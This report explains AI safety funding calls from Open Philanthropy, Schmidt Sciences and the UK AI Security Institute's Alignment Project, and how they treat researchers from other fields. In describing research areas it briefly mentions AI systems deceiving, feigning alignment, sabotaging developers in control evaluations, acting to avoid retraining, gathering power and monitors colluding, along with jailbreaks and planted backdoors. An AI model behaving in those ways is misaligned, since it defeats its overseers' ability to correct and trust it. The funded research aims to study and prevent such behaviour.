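# Calls for AI safety research proposals that invite researchers from outside machine learning

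## The funders, how a call works, and who counts as an outsider

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The field has drawn heavily on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Philanthropic funders have paid for this work since 2015. Since 2025, they and the UK government have put larger sums into open calls that also invite statisticians, economists, mathematicians, physicists, cognitive scientists and others new to the subject.

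Funders usually call these invitations requests for proposals, or RFPs. In an RFP, a funder publicly invites applications for money to research subjects it has named. The main ones have come from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Schmidt Sciences, and the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) but still had, in effect, one main client. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes its role for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can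 join. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports having helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and having funded AI safety since 2015. It published its large technical call, *Request for Proposals* (Open Philanthropy, 2025), under the old name.

Schmidt Sciences is a younger funder, supported by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. According to Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*, it is a US non-profit that dates from 2024 and covers AI, astrophysics, biosciences, climate and the workings of science itself. It ran several AI calls in 2026. One, on the "science of trustworthy AI", offered grants of up to $1 million and a second tier of $1 million to $5 million or more. Effective Altruism's *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes another, a pilot on deceptive behaviour in AI models, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. University at Albany's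 *Schmidt Sciences and Others* summarises a third, on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, which Schmidt Sciences ran jointly with Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

The Alignment Project is harder to classify. UK AISI, as the AI Security Institute is known for short, runs it with money from the UK science department and from a coalition of partners, and only some of those partners are philanthropies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the membership at two dates. At the launch in July 2025, with over £15 million, the backers were:

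- public or largely public bodies: the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA
- companies: Amazon Web Services and Anthropic
- philanthropic and investment funds: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund

By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy had joined, and the total stood at £27 million. UK AISI gave a figure for only one of these contributions, OpenAI's £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It is unknown how much of the rest is philanthropic money. OpenAI and Anthropic build the kind of system that the grants are meant to make safer.

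Little is open to applicants now. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second Alignment Project round for summer 2026. Applications have since closed, and the project's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though UK AISI expects to run other academic grant schemes.

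### How much money

Spending has grown quickly, so a figure means little without its year. In July 2025, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That seems very small for what the article called the largest philanthropic funder in the area. The article also disclosed that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.

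The funder's own number for that year is fourteen times larger. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people and setting up organisations). Scope probably explains most of the gap, since Transformer counted only research projects on two topics. Some of it may also come from the difference between money committed and grants made public. Neither number comes from a disinterested party. The smaller one is the closer match for what was on offer for research in alignment proper, but it is rough.

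Funding rose steeply after 2024. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on its 2025 technical call, more than three times Transformer's estimate for all of 2024. Coefficient Giving puts the wider portfolio at $351 million in 2025 and expects it to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. For comparison, Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including global health and farm animal welfare.

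The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate Transformer used, close to the size of the Open Philanthropy call. Both are smaller than ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Coefficient Giving's yearly totals cover its whole portfolio, including grants made outside open calls, so they overstate what a newcomer could compete for.

### What makes it a call

A fellowship funds a person chosen for their record and gives them a good deal of freedom over what to do, as when Schmidt Sciences awarded $12 million to a list of named researchers for work on beneficial AI. A prize pays for a result after the work is done, so the researcher bears the risk of failure. An RFP pays in advance for a project on a subject the funder chose, and in principle anyone eligible can compete.

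Funders also give a great deal of money without an open call. Their staff decide what work they want, find someone who could do it, and approach that person. Schmidt Sciences takes no unsolicited proposals, so researchers its staff haven't approached can apply only through one of its calls. Coefficient Giving both approaches researchers and runs open calls. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a training placement with the funder's technical AI safety staff, distinguishes "active" grantmaking, such as pitching neglected work to potential grantees, from "passive" grantmaking, which covers handling incoming proposals and drafting future RFPs.

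The difference matters most to outsiders, because grantmakers can only approach people they have heard of, and a grantmaker in AI safety has probably not heard of a statistician who works on clinical trials. A call can reach her. But funders may be moving away from calls. According to a notice reproduced by Granted AI, Coefficient Giving is closing its call on AI governance on 25 January 2026 and shifting staff time towards finding grants itself. That call concerned policy, and the same may not be true of technical work.

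### From published scope to award

A call starts with its scope, the list of research questions that the funder will pay for. According to MATS, drafting a single section at Coefficient Giving usually involves a long literature review and consulting outside experts. The 2025 technical call had 21 research areas, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". An outsider's best idea may therefore be missing from the list simply because nobody on the staff knew the literature. Open Philanthropy was open to work outside the 21 areas, but gave it lower priority.

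In many calls, the next step is an expression of interest (EOI), a short first application that the funder uses to decide whom to invite to the next stage. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words, aimed to reply within two weeks, and urged people to "have a low bar" for sending one. The Alignment Project asked applicants to confirm that their organisation was eligible, then write up to 500 words on the problem, up to 500 on deliverables and timetable, and up to 200 on the budget, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Schmidt Sciences announced no EOI stage for its trustworthy AI call, only a single proposal deadline of 17 May 2026.

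A short first stage takes an afternoon instead of a month, which helps applicants from other fields who are unsure whether their work is relevant. But 300 words leave little room to explain why a method from, say, auction theory applies to language models, and the reader is likely to be an AI specialist.

Applicants who pass the first stage write a full proposal. Open Philanthropy asked for research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget, and recommended sending them within six weeks of the invitation. The Alignment Project gave each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", an expert who spent about four weeks helping to improve the plan, its methods and its costs. This is probably the most useful feature of these calls for an outsider, because the sponsor supplies the familiarity with the field that the applicant lacks. However, only shortlisted applicants get a sponsor,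 and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) rules out individual feedback for those rejected at the first stage.

Funders review proposals differently. Open Philanthropy expected to decide on small grants after the written material and a short video call, with more discussion for large ones. It hoped to finish within about two months of the full proposal. Schmidt Sciences uses its own staff and external reviewers. At the Alignment Project, the research sponsors judged the EOIs, but UK AISI kept them off the final panel so that nobody would judge a proposal they had helped to write. Proposals had to pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the work leads to clear, usable outputs) and the team's capacity to deliver. Each partner in the coalition could then apply its own criteria.

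The Alignment Project awards grants to universities and non-profits through a contract-like agreement, which UK AISI distinguishes from both an unrestricted gift and an ordinary contract. Grants normally pay monthly in arrears against milestones, require a final report, and terminate if the researcher moves to another university. For-profit companies may instead receive venture capital in exchange for a stake. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences cap indirect costs, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 10%, well under what many universities charge on government grants. Applicants may have to persuade their finance office to accept this cap.

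Published timetables are optimistic. UK AISI planned to tell Alignment Project applicants the outcome by 19 November 2025, and the government announced the awards on 20 February 2026.

### Who counts as an outsider

Whether a lead applicant comes from outside machine learning can be judged by their post or by their recent publications. This report counts them as an outsider if either is mainly in another field, such as economics, physics or psychology.

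Helen Marsh, an invented example, is a professor of statistics in a department with no machine learning group. Eight of her last ten papers appeared at machine learning conferences and concern how far one can trust a neural network's stated confidence. Her post makes her an outsider, but judged by her publications she has been an insider for years. If a funder gives her a grant and reports that it has "brought in a statistician", the statement is true but rather misleading, since no one has changed subject. If she moved to a computer science department and went back to her old work on clinical trials, she would be an insider by post and an outsider by publications.

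Counting by department will tend to overstate how many newcomers a call attracted, because many people who publish in machine learning hold posts in other departments. It can also miss newcomers, such as a cryptographer in a computer science department who has never trained a model. Counting by publications requires someone to decide whether, for example, a statistics paper that uses a neural network is a machine learning paper. UK AISI could use either method, because it asked applicants on the EOI form for their organisation and role, a link to a scholarly profile, and five relevant research outputs from the team.

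### Why look outside at all

The funders invite outsiders because some safety questions resemble problems that other fields have studied for decades. Economists have a large theory of how an employer should set terms for a worker whose effort she cannot observe, and a developer supervising an AI system whose work it cannot fully check is in a similar position. Statisticians have long estimated the chances of events too rare to turn up in a sample, and Open Philanthropy wanted nearly the same kind of estimate for language models, the probability of a harmful output that random sampling would never find. UK AISI argues on these grounds that progress "won't come from one discipline alone". UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* describes its topics as ones that the AI safety community "currently underrates", which, if true, is a reason not to wait for that community to study them.

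The doubt about inviting outsiders is that most current safety work needs practical skill with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas call for experiments on such models, and projects had to either study them or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. Schmidt Sciences scores teams on their "relevant technical expertise". When someone asked whether career changers with little research experience could apply to the Alignment Project, UK AISI replied that approval was less likely without evidence of delivering work "in the field". Whether a distinguished economist with no AI papers has such evidence depends on what "the field" means. The same document says grants will not cover training, because teams should already have the skills they need.

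The doubt matters more for some projects than for others. Someone proving a theorem about when a weak supervisor can check a stronger system may never need to train a model, while someone searching for inputs that break a model's safeguards needs that skill from the first day. Outsiders can also bring in collaborators who have it. Relabelling is a separate worry that applies even to the theorist. If an old problem looks like a safety problem, a researcher can describe work she would have done anyway in the words of the call, and a reviewer who does not know her field will have trouble noticing.

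## What the calls say about who may apply and what they will fund

A funder can reject a researcher from another field because she is ineligible, because her question is out of scope, or because reviewers prefer another proposal. Funders often publish the rules on eligibility, scope and scoring in separate documents. The opening page of a call mostly covers eligibility, where all three large calls are least restrictive.

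In 2025, Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" its topics, and added that it had seen many researchers switch into safety work and do it well. UK AISI wrote that the Alignment Project needed people from many fields who "may have never considered this topic before". Schmidt Sciences made no such appeal in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, though *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), its research agenda that sets the call's scope, says that progress will probably need insights from other fields.

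### Who can hold a grant

Open Philanthropy had the loosest rules. It accepted applications from graduate students, academics still looking for a faculty job, existing non-profits, and people who wanted to found an institute. Someone who needed only paid access to commercial models could ask for just that, and might get a faster decision. A psychologist could therefore have requested funding to run a pilot study on several models without promising a whole research programme.

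Schmidt Sciences invites individuals, teams and institutions from universities, national laboratories, institutes and non-profits in any country. Companies are not on its list.

The Alignment Project is also open to any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide, according to UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025), but its detailed rules are tighter. A lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, so most PhD students could join a project but not lead one. UK AISI told independent researchers that they were welcome and would usually get a sponsoring organisation to hold the money, but elsewhere in the document it made this a case-by-case decision. These rules matter less to a tenured economist than to someone between posts, which is probably when many people think of changing subject.

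None of the three funders requires a degree in computer science, and a professor of statistics or philosophy is eligible to apply to all of them.

### Scope sorted by safety problem

Open Philanthropy sorted its 21 research areas by what might go wrong with a language model or by the technique for detecting it. It starred eight areas as favourites, marked three with a dagger to warn of a high bar, and left ten unmarked. It advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid those with a dagger and ideally pick a starred one.

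Seven of the eight starred areas consist mainly of experiments on language models. These include searching for inputs that make a model break its developers' rules and planting a hidden fault in a model to see whether safety training removes it. An outsider without a machine learning collaborator would struggle in any of the seven.

A separate guide by Open Philanthropy (2025) sets out the conditions for each area. It calls them "eligibility criteria", but most apply to the project rather than the applicant, so they belong to scope. For example, proposals on control evaluations, which test whether a set of safeguards would hold if an AI tried to sabotage its developers, had to include tasks resembling valuable real work, a "blue team" to build the safeguards and a "red team" to attack them. Many areas also had "nice-to-have" criteria. The call had no general scoring criteria, so these conditions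 probably did much of what scoring criteria do in other calls.

How a newcomer fared under this scheme depended heavily on her field.

The eighth starred area, on estimating the chance of very rare harmful outputs, suits a statistician, and Open Philanthropy called it a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. Suppose a model gives a catastrophic answer to one prompt in a billion. A tester who tries a million random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it even once. Statisticians often deal with this by importance sampling. They draw prompts from a different distribution, Q, in which bad answers are common, and then weight each draw by how likely it was under the real distribution, P:

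probability of a bad answer = average over draws x from Q of [1 if the answer to x is bad, otherwise 0] × P(x)/Q(x)

Open Philanthropy was willing to fund better ways of sampling rare events, and pointed to two existing families of methods, multilevel splitting and sequential Monte Carlo. But it was keener on "activation extrapolation", which uses a network's internal signals on ordinary inputs to estimate how often an extreme case would occur. It reasoned that some behaviours are too rare, or have too complicated a trigger, for a sampler to find. That is a fair reason, but it means Open Philanthropy favoured the approach that requires some knowledge of a language model's internals over the one that uses statisticians' familiar tools.

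Theorists could study inductive biases, an area Open Philanthropy left unmarked. Inductive biases are the tendencies that make training settle on one of the many solutions that fit the training data. They matter for safety because a model that behaved well in training may have settled on a solution that fails elsewhere. The suggested projects included comparing real training with idealised limits that can be analysed mathematically, and closing the gap between learning theory's poor guarantees and the much better performance that engineers see. A mathematician or a statistical physicist could do either project.

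In the guide, Open Philanthropy still preferred experiments to mathematics wherever an experiment could answer the question. It would consider theory only if the work did not rely on unrealistic assumptions and the researchers checked that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims. This policy is defensible, since a theorem about infinitely large networks may not hold for any network that a company has deployed. It also excludes a good deal of respectable mathematics and requires someone on the team to run the checks.

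The philosopher did worst. The area that suited her best was "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", one of the three marked with a dagger. Its topics included how to tell real progress in alignment from a model pretending to be aligned, how to identify an agent, and whether an AI might hold its goals separately from its beliefs. A philosopher of mind would recognise at least the last two. Newcomers could in principle apply if they were willing to engage deeply with the existing arguments. But for most of the area the funder had in mind people already highly familiar with the debate about AI risk, and for work on agency it wanted a strong record in "philosophically challenging domains".

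Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the high bar: the topic had exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and the funder's staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from off-target ones. Publishing the second reason was honest, but because it concerns the funder rather than the quality of the philosophy, it is a bad sign for outsiders in general. The further a proposal is from what the staff know, the harder it is for them to recognise a good one, and the safest response is to decline.

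Psychologists were somewhere in the middle. One unmarked area was language model "psychology", the study of what motives or decision rules guide a model when it could act in several ways. Open Philanthropy preferred general questions, such as whether it makes sense to speak of a model's goals at all, to lists of one model's goals. Another unmarked area covered how models learn to exploit the errors of the people who rate their answers. Psychologists have long studied errors of judgement, so this looks like a natural area for them. Economists had no area described in their own terms, though a control evaluation is a game between two players.

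The earlier call behind Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards covered only projects on deep learning systems, the large neural networks that underlie modern AI. On its face, this excluded theorists who did not study such networks. The 2025 rule also accepted insights that might transfer to language models, so these theorists could apply if they could argue that their results carried over.

### Schmidt Sciences and the measurement expert

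Schmidt Sciences also sorted its agenda by problem. Its three aims are to characterise and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and interventions that still work in new conditions, and to find ways to oversee AI systems that outperform their human supervisors, including groups of interacting systems. The introduction briefly compares misalignment to robustness in control theory, to the economist's problem of getting an agent to serve a principal, and to the incompleteness of legal contracts, but most of the questions that follow use the vocabulary of machine learning.

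The second aim, unlike the first, takes much of its vocabulary from educational and psychological testing. A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it claims to measure, and predictive validity if its scores forecast behaviour outside the test. If a chatbot passes a test of whether it deceives people, it may be honest, but it may also have recognised that the questions came from a test or learned to avoid certain words. Many people who build tests for AI do not know how to tell these explanations apart, but someone who has spent a career on school examinations or personality questionnaires does.

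Schmidt Sciences said that one common reason proposals fail is that they offer a tool, benchmark or evaluation without a credible argument for its validity. It wanted applicants to consider construct validity, predictive validity, and whether a test stays informative once developers start training models to pass it. A validity argument is not one of the call's scoring criteria, but an applicant who supplies one avoids a fault that evidently causes many proposals to fail. Measurement experts can do this more easily than most machine learning researchers.

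Schmidt Sciences also included problems for other specialists. It wanted estimates of failures so rare that they may never turn up in a finite test, which is close to the problem that Open Philanthropy starred. It also wanted tests that account for a developer knowing more about its model than an evaluator does, and asked when developers have an incentive to reveal what they know. An economist who works on disclosure or auditing would find this familiar, but would have to read several screens into a document about misalignment to reach it.

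### Scope sorted by discipline

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups its topics into sets of questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to their own. One heading covers economic theory and game theory, and another covers learning theory. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025), a notice for academics looking for grants, also lists information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, cognitive science, and benchmark design.

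The two schemes often cover the same topics. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* and Open Philanthropy's theory area are both about how inductive biases and the course of training shape a model's behaviour in new situations. A learning theorist who opens the Alignment Project's agenda finds her field listed by name. In Open Philanthropy's call, she had to read through areas on jailbreaks and backdoors and recognise her subject in a heading near the end of the list. A list of problems works just as well for people who already know AI safety, but it is hard for others to search.

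Sorting by discipline also has drawbacks, because it encourages researchers to start with what they already do and look for a link to safety. UK AISI invited proposals from anyone who saw connections between their research and its two main challenges. Relabelling existing work as safety research starts the same way. With a list of safety problems, applicants at least start from something that might go wrong.

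The agenda also treats disciplines unevenly. UK AISI acknowledged that some headings had far more detail than others because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them, and that many of the alignment questions therefore concerned debate. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge, perhaps a human, decides between them. A newcomer could look under her own discipline and find that many of the ready-made questions were about this technique, which UK AISI favours.

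### How a safety question becomes an economics question

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is the clearest example of a call written this way. It describes the human as a principal and the AI as an agent with its own objectives and private information. Alignment failures are then bad outcomes of a game, and the economist's job is to change the rules so that the agent's best move is one the principal wants.

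One worry is that future AI systems will be able to do things that nobody anticipated. UK AISI restated this as a problem in robust mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that still work when the person setting them knows little about the other side. The starting point is a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do should pay her a fixed share of what she produces.

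Suppose the employer knows of one thing the worker could do, which would produce 100 on average and require effort equivalent to a loss of 16 for her. The employer pays her a share s of whatever she produces. The known option would leave her with 100s − 16 on average after accounting for effort, and she will choose something else only if it leaves her at least as well off. Her average pay is therefore at least 100s − 16, so average output is at least 100 − 16/s. The employer keeps the rest, which is at least (1 − s)(100 − 16/s) on average. This minimum is highest when s is 0.4, where it is 36, and it holds no matter how many other options the worker has that the employer doesn't know about.

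It stops holding if the worker can do serious damage. Suppose she finds a gamble that takes no effort and gains 200 half the time and loses 1,000 the other half, and that the employer cannot make her pay for losses. With s at 0.4, she expects 40 from the gamble and only 24 from honest work, so she gambles. The employer now expects to lose 440.

Carroll's result assumes that no such action exists. UK AISI pointed out that one cannot assume this about a powerful AI, and asked for the best rule when the principal must accept a less useful system to lower the probability of harm. An economic theorist could start on that problem without running a language model.

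Other safety problems are translated into economics in the same way. Deception becomes a question of information design, in which a sender chooses what to reveal to a receiver with different interests. Economists usually take the sender's preferences as fixed, but an AI's trainers can change its preferences after seeing what it does, and an AI that can predict this might act to avoid the change. An agent's tendency to accumulate power becomes partly a question about its discount factor, the weight it puts on future payoffs. An agent that puts no weight on the future has little reason to gather power for later, but it may be less useful, and UK AISI asked how that trade-off works. Where developers use one AI to monitor another, the question is how to stop the two from colluding.

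How much economic theory can help depends on whether AI systems behave like the agents in its models. A language model may have no stable objective to put into the equations. UK AISI partly addressed this under the heading of bounded rationality, where it asked whether other ways of modelling a limited reasoner would change the predictions. A theorist could still write a sound paper on principals and agents that doesn't apply to any real system, and a reviewer would need to know both economics and machine learning to notice.

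The forum version of UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) appeared on 1 August, and applications closed on 10 September. An economist who first came across the subject there had less than six weeks to learn the problem, read some of the suggested literature and write 500 words on it. Many academics are away during that period.

### How reviewers score an outsider

Applications to the Alignment Project had to pass all five criteria, so a brilliant idea could not make up for a weak team. The fifth criterion required expertise, experience and a track record. A strict reading of it, together with UK AISI's warning to career changers, would exclude or discourage many of the people the opening page welcomes.

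UK AISI's application form asked applicants to choose a research area and list five outputs relevant to it. Since many of the areas are disciplines, an economist who chose economic theory could presumably list her papers on contracts, and a cognitive scientist could list her experiments on reasoning. In a call organized by safety problem, the relevant outputs for a project on jailbreaks are papers on jailbreaks, which researchers from other fields are unlikely to have. Letting applicants list work from their own field may be the most important practical effect of organizing a call by discipline, but it depends on reviewers accepting that work as relevant.

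Actionability was the awkward criterion for theorists. UK AISI wanted applicants to explain how others would use their results and to consider the needs of industry or regulators, which is difficult to do for a theorem. But UK AISI also said that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work and that it accepted research papers as deliverables. It told applicants that a larger budget would not count against them if they justified it.

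Newcomers face more obstacles at Schmidt Sciences, where reviewers consider whether the team has enough time for the project as well as its technical expertise. In the upper tier, for grants above $1 million, Schmidt Sciences gives priority to projects that are demonstrably a primary focus for the lead investigator. A statistician who has spent ten years on clinical trials can't show that unless she is ready to give up most of her other work. The rule is a sensible defence against researchers relabelling their existing work as AI safety, but it also works against people who are trying to switch fields.

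Schmidt Sciences was also most interested in funding the upper tier. The lower tier is more realistic for most newcomers, and its grants of up to $1 million over one to three years are still substantial in economics or philosophy. Both tiers use the same criteria, but the lower tier has a lower bar.

The preference for collaborations among several investigators and laboratories disadvantages theorists who work alone, but it helps measurement experts who team up with a machine learning laboratory. They get credit for the partnership and gain the technical expertise that reviewers look for. Schmidt Sciences also offers software engineering help, computing resources and credits for commercial models, which partly make up for a psychologist's or economist's lack of a laboratory. UK AISI offered cloud computing too, and help from an expert for shortlisted applicants.

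### Were any calls written for social scientists?

None of the three technical calls was written mainly for social scientists. The Alignment Project's economics page comes closest, but it is for theorists. A labour economist who studies wages, or a political scientist who runs surveys, would find little in it to work on. UK AISI said it would accept non-technical applications, including policy studies and international relations, provided they matched its priorities and passed the same criteria. Those priorities concern preventing misaligned systems from causing harm, so this is a narrow opening.

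Open Philanthropy had separate calls for AI governance and for the real-world effects of language models. Its 2025 guide referred anyone whose big idea for aligning superintelligent systems was really policy or advocacy to another of its calls, and the main page referred applicants whose proposals did not fit to the governance call. The call on real-world effects, issued in 2023, covered a subject for which economists and survey researchers already have methods. Of all the funders' calls, these two came closest, by subject, to inviting social scientists.

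Separating the technical and governance calls can leave out useful research that fits neither. A sociologist of organisations might help explain why a company's safety checks fail under commercial pressure, which is only partly a technical question. The technical call was for work on language models, and the governance call was for work on policy.

### Time and overheads

Grant length matters a lot to someone who has to learn a field. Open Philanthropy expected single projects to last between six months and two years, and Schmidt Sciences pays for one to three years. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the fund in general. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* assumes four to six months throughout.

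In four months, an economist who already has a model in mind could write a paper, but a newcomer who wants to hire a postdoctoral researcher may not have filled the post. UK AISI allowed applicants to include time for recruitment in their timetable and to ask for a later start. It would also pay for part of a PhD, but not a full four years. These terms help newcomers, but the shortest grants still suit people who already know what they will work on.

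UK AISI was more generous on indirect costs than the other two, which capped them at 10%. UK AISI let applicants claim 20% of labour costs without further paperwork, or calculate their own figure and have it reviewed.

For a project with £200,000 of salaries and £50,000 of other direct costs, UK AISI's simple option would give the university £40,000 for overheads, while Open Philanthropy's limit of 10% of direct costs would give it £25,000. The gap is widest for projects that are nearly all salary. Most work in economics, philosophy and pure mathematics is like this, so UK AISI's formula happens to favour the disciplines it was trying to attract. Some universities waive overheads on donations, so Open Philanthropy offered to send the money as a gift where that would bring the charge within its limit.

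### The calls side by side

The table sets out the three calls as the funders published them.

| | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | UK AISI, Alignment Project, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Very open: graduate students, academics, non-profits, founders of new institutes | Universities, national laboratories, institutes and non-profits, worldwide | Universities, non-profits and companies, worldwide; lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host; independent researchers need a host |
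| Scope | 21 areas sorted by safety problem: 8 starred, 10 unmarked, 3 with a high bar; must study language models or transfer to them | Three aims sorted by safety problem, with a strong interest in valid measurement | Questions sorted by discipline, from theoretical to empirical; non-technical work allowed if it fits |
| Scoring | No general criteria; conditions and preferences for each area | Fit with agenda, rigour, impact, feasibility, team expertise, cost; preference for several investigators; upper tier gives priority to a lead's primary focus | Must pass all five: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, ability to deliver |
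| Grant size | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more | Typically £50,000 to £1 million |
| Indirect costs | Up to 10% of direct costs | Up to 10% | None, 20% of labour costs, or the host's own calculation subject to review |

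## How many researchers applied and how the field was narrowed

Of the three large funders, only UK AISI has published how many applications it received. The first round of its Alignment Project drew more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 (about 13%) and funded 60 of those (59%), for an overall success rate of just under 8%.

The true rates are probably a little lower, because "800+" is a minimum. With 890 applications, the overall rate would be 6.7%. The rate is low partly because UK AISI asked for a short first application and encouraged people to apply when unsure whether their idea was in scope.

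The number of applications to UK AISI is not the number of researchers who applied, because one person could send several distinct proposals. There was also no limit on the number from one university. UK AISI has not said whether the 800 include applications that failed the eligibility check, and counting those can change a success rate considerably. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, reports its rate with and without desk rejections, the applications that staff turn down without a full review. In *April 2023* (2023), Bergal, Zhang and colleagues gave an acceptance rate of 37.4% for all applications and 50.0% without desk rejections, which implies that about a quarter of the applications were desk rejections.

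Applicants came from 42 countries, and the UK government reported that the 60 projects came from 8. The drop may have happened because most countries sent few applications. At a success rate of 7.5%, a country that sent nine had about an even chance of winning nothing. UK AISI hasn't published applications by country, so outsiders can't tell whether that explains the drop or whether reviewers favoured some countries.

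### How UK AISI narrowed the field

UK AISI first checked each applicant's eligibility and the host organisation's registration and finances. The research sponsors, the experts who would later help shortlisted applicants, then judged the EOIs against the five published criteria. When asked which criterion was most decisive, UK AISI replied that it judged each EOI as a whole. It intended to shortlist applicants based on how likely they were to be funded eventually, and it set no quota.

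UK AISI planned to send out results on 17 September 2025, one week after the deadline. If most applications arrived near the deadline, as they usually do, the reviewers had to assess about 160 in total each working day. UK AISI has not said how many reviewers it had or whether it kept to the date, and they could have started early on EOIs that arrived in August. But reviewers can assess a familiar kind of proposal much faster than one that applies, say, coding theory to language models, so if the rush hurt anyone, it was probably applicants from outside machine learning.

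UK AISI rejected at least 699 applications at the first stage and only 41 at the second. It gave no individual feedback to those rejected at the first stage, so a cryptographer with a good idea and a poor explanation of it could not have told whether the idea or the explanation was the problem. Applicants were allowed to revise a proposal and resubmit it in a later round, but UK AISI has no similar round planned.

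The 101 shortlisted applicants had until 15 October to turn their EOIs into full proposals with itemised budgets. Each worked with a sponsor whom UK AISI assigned based on the proposal's subject. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, and a moderation board then considered them before the final decisions. UK AISI has not published the reviewers' names or fields, so applicants cannot tell whether anyone from their own field read their proposals. Each partner could also apply its own criteria, so some of the 41 unfunded applicants may have satisfied the panel but found no partner willing to fund them.

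The 59% success rate at the second stage may reflect growth in the fund as much as the quality of the proposals. UK AISI had announced a little over £15 million when it drew up the shortlist, and £27 million by the time it announced the awards. If the 60 projects share the full £27 million, they receive £450,000 each on average. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, a third of the shortlist. This estimate is rough because some of the £27 million may be cloud computing credits, and the new partners may have promised their money well before it was made public. Still, shortlisted applicants' chances probably improved a lot when OpenAI, Microsoft and the others joined.

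### What a sponsor is worth to a newcomer

Sponsors helped applicants improve their methods and costs, think through risks, and sharpen their "theory of change", the account of how the research would make AI systems safer. They also did a final check before submission.

Most of this help is more useful to someone who doesn't know the field. An auction theorist who wants to study AI systems that bid against one another, for example, can write the model and prove the theorem without help. But she may not know that a safety group has already tested something similar, that developers can inspect a system's internal signals (which no auctioneer can do with a human bidder), or what a developer would need from her theorem before using it. An established safety researcher already knows these things or has colleagues who will tell her, while the auction theorist may have only the sponsor to ask.

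Help from a sponsor could also favor applicants who share the sponsor's vocabulary. The sponsor can start improving their experiment on the first day, while four weeks with an outsider may be spent mostly on explaining terms. UK AISI also told applicants that this stage typically takes three weeks, not four. Where no sponsor knew the applicant's discipline well, the help may have been limited to tidying the budget.

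No published figure tests either view. UK AISI has not said how newcomers on the shortlist fared compared with established safety researchers. Even if it did, the sponsors picked the shortlist, so a high success rate could reflect their judgement of the EOIs as well as the value of their help. A better test would be to have reviewers who don't know the applicants score both the EOIs and the full proposals, and see whether newcomers improved more than established researchers.

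The closest evidence comes from a 2015 call by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Open Philanthropy, whose staff took part in the review, judged that one staff member had probably saved some value on about ten projects by helping to design their budgets. This is Open Philanthropy's estimate of its own usefulness, and it covers only budgets.

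Open Philanthropy also had an informal version of the sponsor. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) describes his grantmaking there as mostly trying to get better proposals, for example by steering applicants towards more ambitious ones. In his main example, a researcher asked for $10,000 of computing and, after several conversations, received a $1 million grant with a collaborator to start a much larger project in software verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should). They say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without those conversations. However, Mendel chose this example for a recruitment post, and it began before the 2025 call opened.

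### Demand for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding". It made applying as easy as it could. People could send an expression of interest even if they weren't sure they would accept the money, and someone could ask for start-up funds for a university post while considering a job in industry. The number of expressions of interest would therefore be a better measure of interest in the subject than of how many people were ready to do the work.

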